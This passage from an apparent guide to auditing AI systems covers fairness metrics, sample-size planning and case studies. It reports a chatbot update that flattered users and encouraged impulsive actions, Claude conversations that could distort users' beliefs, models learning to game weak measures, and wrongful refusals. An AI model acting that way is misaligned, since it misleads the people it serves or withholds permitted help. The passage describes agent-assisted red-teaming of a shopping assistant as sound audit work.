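| Client rates its staff by how many customers smile | Client mistakes a smile for satisfaction | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The last two rows have the same score, although one describes a wasted photograph and the other a bonus that someone could lose. An auditor should therefore check severity separately before dropping any low-scoring row.

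For the first row, the auditors would need to test the booth with people. They could invite a varied group of customers, including some who are autistic, and count the sessions that end without a photo. Retraining the detector would not help, because it is correct when it finds no smile. For the second row, the auditors would compare false negative rates on newly labelled photographs. Suppose the detector misses 14% of smiling older customers with darker skin and 5% of smiling younger customers with lighter skin. A booth that serves 30 people from the first group each day would fail about four of them, and because that is several times a day, the occurrence score would rise to 4 and the total to 12. For the third row, the auditors would inspect the storage settings and look for saved images.

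At the reflection stage, Raji and colleagues suggest retraining the model on more diverse data and treating a smile as a pose that suits photographs rather than a sign of happiness. The automatic trigger would stay off until the customer chose it on the screen, and a notice would explain how the booth stores face data. The company could then approve the launch. The on-screen choice would probably help most, provided the booth also has an ordinary button. It deals with the first row completely, and customers whose smiles the detector misses could use the button instead.

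### When the audit may end in cancellation

The second imagined client wants the child-abuse screening tool. The five stages are the same, but an error can do far more damage. False alarms can overwhelm staff, and the use of children's records raises an immediate privacy problem. In the testing stage, auditors would run counterfactual tests on a range of family profiles, varying details that correlate with race or poverty.

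Raji and colleagues conclude that the company might stall or cancel this project. It would have to look further into the ethics of the use and decide whether its team could carry out the mitigation plan. Most errors in the photo booth are easy to correct with a button, but a family whose child was removed because of a false alarm has no such easy remedy.

A company can't make this decision with FMEA alone, because the method doesn't examine the product's purpose. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* gives the example of software that classifies people by gender. An FMEA might make the software slightly safer, but it wouldn't address the objection to automating the task at all. Whether to automate it is a question for the scoping stage, before the company has spent money on a model it will be reluctant to abandon.

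### What happened with a real system

An audit of software that detects hip fractures shows the testing stage on an actual product. The software found 95.5% of fractures and the best radiologist 94.5%, according to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022). The auditor then reviewed the individual errors and noticed that many involved abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease. The data had no label for these cases, so someone had to add one. Liu and colleagues report an error rate of 50% in this group, compared with 2.5% overall.

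Auditors can also find patterns that aren't there. If they compare 20 groups and treat any result with a 5% or lower probability of arising by chance as a problem, they have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent and no real differences exist. Liu and colleagues therefore treat such comparisons as a way to find possible problems, which auditors should then confirm in a large enough sample.

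If further monitoring confirmed the problem, the obvious remedy would be to stop using the software on patients with deformed hips. But Liu and colleagues warn that excluding a group can create a two-tier service. The photo booth's button would have the same drawback if it were slower or produced worse pictures.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

Auditors may find that the documents they need are scattered across several teams or don't exist. Raji and colleagues allow auditors either to have the product team write the missing documents or to write them themselves. This is better than nothing, but a datasheet written two years after the data collection records only what people remember. A creation date later than the auditors' request is one sign of this problem. Auditors shouldn't count a document they had to commission as evidence that the team followed a careful process at the time.

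Teams can also fill in a checklist by rote, so Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions. A team can simply tick yes to "Did you test for bias?", but it has to have done the work to answer "Which groups did you compare, and which had the worst result?" Auditors should be suspicious when several products have identical answers, or when none of the answers mentions a problem.

If the company sets the launch date before the audit starts, the auditors can usually test only what fits in the time left. One research manager interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* had a month to build each dataset for adversarial tests. The signs of this problem in the audit file are high-scoring FMEA rows with no test result and serious findings that everyone has agreed to fix after launch.

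Mitigation plans often fail because nobody is responsible for them. Interviewees said that some fixes could take months or years and that there were no clear rules about which could wait, so the product team decided based on its own priorities. An item such as "improve performance for older users" is likely to reappear in the next audit unless it has a named person, a deadline and a test of whether the fix worked.

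### Which systems to audit, and how equal is equal enough

SMACTR begins after the company has decided to audit a product. Raji and colleagues don't specify how to choose the product, except to note that the choice depends on the industry, the organisation and the audit team's resources. Relying on teams to volunteer works badly. Interviewees said that optional ethics reviews were used inconsistently, and a team that expects an audit to find problems has the most reason not to volunteer. A company could instead rank its products by how many people they affect and how hard the damage is to reverse. It could also audit a few supposedly low-risk products at random to check the ranking.

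The other open question is how small a gap between groups has to be to be acceptable. Suppose retraining the booth's detector cuts the miss rate for older customers with darker skin from 14% to 8%, while the comparison group stays at 5%. Engineers will want to know whether that is enough. According to Raji and colleagues, safety engineers define how much risk they will tolerate, and something similar could be possible for ethics, but the paper doesn't propose a figure. The company therefore has to choose its own threshold, preferably before anyone sees the results.

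### Auditing a chatbot that keeps changing

Unlike a photo booth, a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use to define at the scoping stage. It may help the same person with a recipe, a cover letter and a dispute with a landlord. For this reason, the interviewees in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* doubted that FMEA would suit large language models. One solution is to audit the uses separately. Auditors can sample real conversations, with personal details removed, and group them by what the user was trying to do. They then write a short FMEA for each use that could seriously harm someone.

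The riskiest uses may be rare. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns a claim for welfare benefits, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about two such conversations. Auditors should therefore draw a separate sample of perhaps 300 conversations from each high-risk use. They still need a random sample of everything else, because the remaining conversations may include uses that nobody thought of. A product that hasn't launched has no conversations to sample, but its predecessor or a small pilot may provide some.

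Auditors turn each FMEA row into a set of test prompts that can run automatically on every new version of the chatbot. The set should include variants for different groups, and each prompt should run several times. Part of the set should stay fixed so that auditors can compare versions. They should keep the rest from the developers and replace it regularly, or the company may end up training the chatbot to pass the test.

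A good result applies only to the version that the auditors tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence expires when the model, its data sources or its tools change, and that companies should document each change and retest whatever it affects. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* describes a large change between versions of a classifier that scores comments for toxicity. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but by the fifth version performance was much more even.

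*Pragmatic auditing* (2024), which describes a procedure tested in pilots, recommends continuous auditing because developers revise these systems so quickly. All five stages every few weeks would be too much, so the size of the re-audit should depend on what has changed. A company might use triggers like these:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any release, including a change to filters or to the chatbot's standing instructions | Automated tests on the fixed prompts, with results compared by group |
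| New or retrained model | The same tests, plus new prompts, human review of a sample and an updated model card |
| New tool, data source or memory feature | Mapping, FMEA and testing for the uses it affects |
| New country, language, age group or type of customer | Everything, starting with scoping |
| Serious incident, or a monitored measure that passes a preset limit | Investigation of that failure, and a search for it in other uses |
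| A year without a full audit | Everything |

Small changes can add up without setting off any of the larger triggers, which is the reason for the last row.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

Testing on this scale needs automation, so auditors must decide which tasks to leave to people. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among human auditors and four AI agents, and tests it on a simulated shopping assistant. One agent suggests prompts that might make the assistant fail, a second flags possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafts the report. The human auditors can edit or reject what these three agents produce, and only they decide how to continue a conversation. The fourth agent groups finished reports for the company's responsible AI staff, who judge which findings matter.

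The researchers tested the first three agents with 71 students, most of whom had never done this kind of work. Each student spent 12 minutes looking for failures with the agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half started with the agents. The average share of prompts that caused a failure was 4.0% without the agents and 14.2% with them. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 found no failures either way. Individual students also tried a wider range of attacks with the agents, although the group as a whole tried every type both with and without them.

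Part of that increase may come from a change in the students' judgement. They decided themselves whether a prompt had caused a failure, and when they had the agents' help, they saw the Detector's opinion before deciding. No independent expert rated the conversations. The students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with help and 14% without it.

The students also left much of the thinking to the agents. The Detector flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, but students finally counted only 51 as successful attacks, and several complained that it flagged harmless answers. Yet in 96% of the flagged exchanges, they recorded the same category of failure as the Detector. They also submitted 150 of the 160 agent-drafted reports unchanged. This was a short classroom exercise, and professional auditors with more time might check more carefully. Even so, requiring a person to approve each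 finding offers little protection if that person approves almost everything. Auditors could record their own verdict before seeing the Detector's, though the study did not test this.

The suggested prompts gave students ideas when they were stuck, but some began to write prompts in the same style. A company that relies on one prompt generator may therefore keep testing for the same kinds of failure. People from the groups most at risk should write some of the prompts before they see any suggestions.

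Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI in online retail. The practitioners wanted to replay a successful attack after the company had fixed the problem, which requires a record of the whole conversation and its settings. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents. If the failure rate falls between two audits, the chatbot may have improved, or an updated Detector may be missing more failures. To tell which, auditors can save the conversations from the earlier audit and run the updated Detector on them.

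## Why good scores can hide unfair results

A falling failure rate can mislead an auditor, and so can good scores on accuracy, detection or user satisfaction. A system can do well on any of these measures while treating some people badly, often without anyone having falsified anything. The causes differ, so a check that exposes one may miss the others.

### Small groups barely move an average

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions about people and gets 95% of them right. Of those decisions, 500 concern members of a minority, and the system gets only 80% of these right.

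| | Decisions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 9,100 | 400 | 95.8% |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

A member of the minority is nearly five times as likely as anyone else to get a wrong decision (20% against 4.2%). The group receives 5% of all decisions but 20% of the wrong ones.

The aggregate score hides this because it is a weighted average:

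A = w × a + (1 − w) × b,

where a is the accuracy for the minority, b the accuracy for everyone else, and w the minority's share of the decisions. Here w is 0.05, so if accuracy for the minority fell from 80% to 60%, the aggregate score would drop by just one point. In fact, a score of 95% is compatible with any accuracy at all for a group this small. A system that got every minority decision wrong and every other decision right would also score 95%.

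An aggregate score can even rise when a change makes the system worse for the minority. Suppose engineers retrain the system, and accuracy rises by one point for the majority but falls by 15 points for the minority. The system now makes 95 more correct decisions about the majority and 75 fewer about the minority, so its aggregate score rises to 95.2%. A team that always releases the higher-scoring version would release this one, even though the minority's error rate has risen from 20% to 35%.

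*Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, a literature review, reports that image-reading systems in radiology and dermatology sometimes do worse for darker skin tones and under-represented groups even when their overall accuracy looks high. The hip-fracture software, which did badly on abnormal bones, is another example.

Averaging over jobs can hide unfair results just as averaging over people can, as it did at pymetrics. A breakdown by group can also be too coarse, since a good score for women overall may hide poor results for darker-skinned women.

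### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Even an audit that carefully broke down results by race could have found one widely used US health-care algorithm fair. Hospitals used it to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. Hospitals asked the doctors of those above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

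The developers wanted to find the patients who would need the most care. Medical records do not show future need, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Cost seemed a reasonable proxy because sick people generally cost more, and the algorithm did not use race.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their later costs and health. They tested whether the score was calibrated across races, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y:

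E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

The algorithm passed when cost was the outcome. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The algorithm failed when health was the outcome measured. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

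Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle with transport, childcare or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients have less trust in health care and face discrimination by doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because the lower costs were real.

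To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so the count could understate the gap.

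The researchers also trained three models of their own in the same way, each to predict a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
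| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these targets, and all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. But the choice of target almost doubled the number of Black patients in the top group.

Doctors did little to correct the error, although they saw patients' records as well as the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference well within the range of chance. Selecting those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%. Auditors should therefore be wary of counting a human reviewer as a safeguard when the reviewer starts from the same misleading score.

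When Obermeyer and colleagues told the developer what they had found, the developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They began an unpaid collaboration to build a better predictor for a future version.

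Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the algorithm as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division. The company defended it publicly, saying the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but hospitals were using the score to find sick patients. New York regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

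Five years after the problem was publicised, Obermeyer said in Senate testimony that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). He added that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

### A denominator that leaves out the failures

A percentage can also mislead because of what it is a percentage of. For years, Facebook published a "proactive detection rate" for content that broke its rules:

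proactive rate = removed content that Facebook's systems found first ÷ all removed content.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (2021) gives a rate of 96.7% for violence and incitement on Facebook, based on 13.6 million removals. For hate speech the rate was over 97%, up from 23.6% when the company first reported it, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) by Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity.

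This calculation leaves out hate speech that Facebook never removed. Internal documents that former product manager Frances Haugen made public in 2021 contained estimates of how much the company missed. Shacknews' *Facebook only moderates 3-5% of hateful content* quotes one that put the share of hate the company acted on at "as little as 3-5%", and the share of violence and incitement at 0.6%. In a September 2019 post shown in Gizmodo's *Facebook Struggles to Stop Hate Speech and Will Continue to Do so*, an employee cited an earlier estimate of about 2% for hate speech and doubted that the company could soon get beyond 10–20%.

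Both percentages can be right, as these invented figures show. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts and the company removes 400, including 388 that its systems found before users reported them. The proactive rate is 97%, but 96% of the hateful posts are still up. If the company stopped responding to user reports, it would remove only those 388 posts, and the proactive rate would rise to 100% even though the company was removing less hate speech.

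The rate is also easy to mistake for a removal rate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021) reports that Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), which assesses technology companies' policies, describes a similar figure, 95%, as the share of identified hate speech that Facebook proactively removes. Neither description matches Rosen's definition of the metric.

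In his reply, Rosen conceded the main point, that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and said the company considered prevalence more important. About 5 in every 10,000 content views on Facebook were views of hate speech, and that figure had fallen by almost half in three quarters. He defended the low number of removals by saying that the company set a high threshold for automatic removal because hasty deletion would silence people who were describing or condemning hate speech. It could show doubtful posts to fewer people instead. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the low internal figure counted only automatic removals and left out posts that the company demoted or took down after human review. According to Daily Maverick, the company would not say what percentage of hate speech it demoted.

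Stone's objection means that the internal estimates probably understate what Facebook did overall. It is also unclear what they measure, since OODA Loop describes the 3–5% as a share of *views* of hate speech rather than of posts. But neither doubt makes the proactive rate a good measure of enforcement, because it would be just as high whether the company caught most hate speech or very little of it.

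Prevalence is a better measure because it includes what the company missed. But most views on Facebook are of harmless content, so prevalence can be low even if the company removes only a small share of the hate speech. A prevalence of 0.05% still means 500,000 views of hate speech in every billion views. Prevalence is also an average over all users. The leaked documents described weaker moderation in countries where English is not the main language, so a person there could see far more hate speech than the published average.

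### Users who like a harmful answer

User approval is an attractive measure because it comes from the people the product is for. OpenAI relied on it in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

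Training was part of the cause. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

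The update then went through the usual review. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions before release, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared results. These users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

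Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch, however, said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so an auditor would have found a written standard but no deployment evaluation to check it.

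OpenAI chose to launch the model because user signals were positive, even though a few people were uneasy about it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and user feedback showed that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block future launches even when A/B results look good.

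The A/B tests were a weak check because they used much the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, and thumbs ratings were among the measures it normally used in A/B tests. A model that is better at pleasing people should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. User feedback still helped reveal the problem within days of the full launch. OpenAI's account gives no figures for the A/B tests, so it is hard to say whether a closer look at them would have given a warning.

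The episode concerned one update, but a study of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a similar pattern in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for what they call disempowerment potential, in three forms:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, as when the assistant confirms that a user's relatives are conspiring against them.
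- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands over moral judgements, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

To measure how common these were, the researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In validation, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

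The most common severe form was reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. The overall rates also hid large differences between subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

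To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline for all rated conversations. This was true of all three forms. It was also true across subjects, so the rate was not higher simply because people rated relationship advice more generously than help with code.

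In conversations with signs of actual harm, thumbs-up rates fell well below the baseline when users seemed to have adopted a value judgement or taken an action that did not reflect their own values. This is partly because the researchers identified many of these cases from users' expressions of regret. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the rates stayed above the baseline, and users who believe something false have no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

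Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a more benign explanation for the high ratings, which is that people may knowingly choose to defer. Patients defer to doctors, and someone who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to have one written for them. The researchers rated single conversations and interviewed no one, so they could not tell a considered choice from one the user would later regret. Deference is a plausible explanation for the ratings of conversations in which people delegated a message or a decision. It is less convincing for reality distortion, because hardly anyone would knowingly ask to be misled, although some people may want reassurance more than the truth.

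The researchers also measured potential harm more often than actual harm, and they could not know how the same users would have rated a different answer. They had ratings only from users who chose to give them, and these users may differ from those who did not. Despite these limits, the study gives an auditor good reason not to treat a high approval rate as evidence that a chatbot is harmless.

Training on human preferences does not necessarily make a model more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and can supply the reward signal in training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. The share of disempowering answers changed little. The preference model did not have the strong bias that the raw ratings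 suggested, but using it to select answers did not correct the problem either.

### What happens when a number decides the outcome

A measure can mislead even when nobody is trying to raise the score, and it can become even less reliable once a launch or a bonus depends on it. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco trace this idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how they will be assessed start to work on the measure instead of the goal behind it.

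*The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) describes how the US bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products it sold to each customer as a sign of a lasting relationship and put intense pressure on staff to raise it. Employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. The number went up while the relationships it was supposed to measure got worse. Volkswagen went further and designed software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

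A team can also improve a fairness score without helping the people it is meant to protect. The invented hiring tool from the first section had an impact ratio of 0.85 but rejected 30 of group B's 100 qualified applicants. If the team adjusted the tool to recommend ten more unqualified applicants from group B, the impact ratio would rise to 0.95, but the tool would still reject the same 30 qualified people.

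A tool that should fail can pass if it is tested repeatedly, even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is 0.78, just below the four-fifths (0.80) threshold, and the measured ratio varies by chance between test samples with a standard deviation of 0.03. A single test then has about a 25% chance of giving a pass. If the team makes small changes that have no real effect and tests each version on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is about 77%. The launch file might contain only the successful test, so an auditor should ask how many others there were.

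Gasser and colleagues argue that AI makes the problem worse because developers can feed a measure directly into training. A bank clerk has to decide to open a fake account, whereas a model can learn to exploit a weak measure without anyone intending it. The GPT-4o update is an example, since OpenAI did not intend the model to flatter users. Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident. OpenAI disclosed that this happened with several standard benchmarks for GPT-4, which makes it harder to tell whether a high score reflects ability or familiarity with the questions.

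They also maintain that every metric becomes less reliable under enough pressure. Their examples show that this is common, but how quickly it happens must depend on the metric. A developer can quickly learn to pass a fixed set of public questions, but would find it much harder to fake a low error rate on new cases that someone else has selected and labelled.

### Why auditors still need metrics

The usual alternative to a metric is human judgement, which is often biased too. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist, said in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database that his team had compared algorithms with human decision-makers in public health, criminal justice and education. He said the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people. Those analyses were unpublished, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with the hospital study, in which doctors had far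 more information than a risk score and still enrolled almost the same proportion of Black patients as random selection would have.

People also discovered most of the problems described here through measurement. No individual patient could have noticed that Black patients were sicker at the same risk score, and neither could a doctor who saw a few dozen of them. Finding this required records from tens of thousands of people and a second outcome to compare with cost. Even Facebook's proactive rate was informative at first, when a rate of 23.6% showed that the company was leaving most of the work of finding hate speech to its users.

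People inside a company can also use a number as evidence when they argue for a change. An engineer who says that a product seems worse for older customers is easy to put off, but a measured gap in error rates is harder to dismiss. Thomas, one of the sharper critics of metrics, still values them as a way to get beyond hunches. She recommends using several metrics alongside accounts from people the system affects, and not combining the metrics into a single score.

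OpenAI's expert testers were right to be uneasy about GPT-4o, and the company was wrong to overrule them. But the testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and one success is weak evidence that such impressions are reliable. To judge their reliability, OpenAI would need a record of every launch at which testers felt something was off, including the ones where nothing turned out to be wrong.

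## Choosing measures that can show failure

When a launch date is close, people can explain away a tester's unease or a bad test result. A company can make this harder by writing down, before testing starts, which results would count against the system. These criteria need to define failure specifically, as in "we will hold the release if the tool rejects more than 10% of qualified applicants in any group", because a team can accept almost any result under a goal like "accuracy should be high".

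A self-critical metric is a measure chosen because it would show failure. The term is not an established standard, so auditors who use it should define it.

Errors that cost the company little money are a good place to start measuring. A lender that turns away a reliable borrower loses some interest, while the borrower may lose a house. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, recommend looking at a system's "error profile", the pattern of its errors by type and by group. If false positives and false negatives are badly out of balance, or one group gets far more errors than another, they would presume that the company should disclose more unless it can show otherwise.

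### A working set of measures

| Measure | Formula | What it can reveal | How a team could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group error rate | Wrong decisions ÷ all decisions, for the group where this is highest | Harm that an aggregate score hides | Merge a badly served group with a larger one, or drop it as too small |
| Gap between groups | Highest group error rate − lowest | How many extra errors the worst-served group gets | Make results worse for the best-served group |
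| Ratio between groups | Lowest group selection rate ÷ highest | Relative disadvantage, even when few people succeed | Select more unqualified people from the disadvantaged group |
| Missed-harm rate | Harmful outputs the safeguards let through ÷ all harmful outputs in the sample | Failures that a count of blocked outputs leaves out | Test only obvious harms, or block nearly everything |
| Wrongful-refusal rate, by group | Harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests from the group | Safeguards that shut out some users, such as people who write in dialect | Replace refusals with vague answers |
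| Successful appeals | Appeals upheld ÷ appeals decided | Wrong decisions that earlier checks missed | Make appealing difficult, or press reviewers to reject appeals |
| Untested uses | Sampled real uses that match no test ÷ all sampled real uses | Blind spots in the tests | Define test categories so broadly that everything matches |

Some of these measures work best in pairs. A chatbot that refuses every request has a missed-harm rate of zero and a wrongful-refusal rate of 100%, so a team can't fake success on both. A team can narrow the gap between groups by making results worse for the best-served group, but the worst-group error rate will stay the same.

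To measure the missed-harm rate, people need to review a sample of cases chosen regardless of whether the safeguards flagged them. Otherwise the denominator leaves out the missed cases, as it did in Facebook's proactive rate. If reviewers uphold 60% of appeals, that does not mean 60% of all decisions are wrong, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case.

The measured worst-group error rate tends to overstate the true one when there are many small groups. If 20 groups of 200 people all had a true error rate of 5%, the highest measured rate would typically be about 8% by chance, so auditors should confirm the result on new cases.

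### The limits of the four-fifths rule

The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, treats the four-fifths rule as a guide with exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 80% may still show adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A ratio below 80% may not show adverse impact if the numbers are small. For example, if a tool selects half of a large group and four of the ten applicants in a small group, the ratio is 80%, but one more rejection in the small group would lower it to 60%.

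Fairness software often reduces the four-fifths rule to a single calculation. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue that the result is not a legal finding. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and employers can defend a practice as necessary for the business. The ratio also changes if the auditor counts rejections instead of selections. If a tool accepts 98% of group A and 94% of group B, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.96, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold, but the tool rejects group B at three times the rate of group A (6% versus 2%).

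The rule may also lose its official status. The Justice Department has concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. But Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that rescinding the guidelines would not remove disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into law in 1991. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it, according to the National Law Review. Employers would still have reason to compare outcomes by group, but they would have to justify their own threshold.

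### How many cases an audit needs

An audit can miss a real gap because it tested too few people. To plan for this, auditors choose two numbers. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the groups are really equal, and is usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists, and is usually 80%. With equal numbers from each group, a formula given by Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, becomes

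n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂)] ÷ (e₁ − e₂)²,

where n is the number of cases per group and e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates to tell apart. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and 80% power.

An auditor needs about 1,060 cases per group to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 8% (7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009), and about 3,780 per group to distinguish 5% from 6.5%.

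Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 cases at random, and 500 of them come from the group with the 8% error rate. Comparing those 500 with the other 9,500 gives a power of 68%, so the audit would miss the gap almost one time in three. Random sampling would need about 13,300 cases to reach 80% power. If the auditor oversamples the smaller group and takes 1,060 cases from each, 2,120 cases are enough to reach 80%. The auditor must then weight the two groups by their real shares of all cases when calculating the overall error rate.

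The sample should count only cases the measure applies to, so for a false negative rate, all 1,060 must be qualified applicants. If 40% of a group's applicants are qualified, the auditor has to assess about 2,650 applicants from that group to find enough qualified ones.

Audits often include far too few people in each subgroup to detect differences in error rates reliably. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a fairness benchmark for clinical models with 78 patient subgroups in its test data. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and 54 subgroups had fewer than 500. The smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. With 308 people in each of two groups, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the error rate is 5% in one group and about 11% in the other.

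*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a four-person group by chance about 6% of the time, so no result for that group could be significant at the 5% level. The auditor can pool several months of data or review each of the four cases by hand.

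A finding of "no significant difference" may therefore mean only that the sample was small. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors may prefer to reverse the test and assume the system is unfair until the data show that the gap is below a tolerance. If both groups really have a 5% error rate and the tolerance is two points, showing this takes about 1,860 cases per group. The reversal changes the company's incentives, because a small sample now makes it harder for the system to pass.

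### When a test finds no failures

A test for a rare harm may find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval when a trial records no adverse events.

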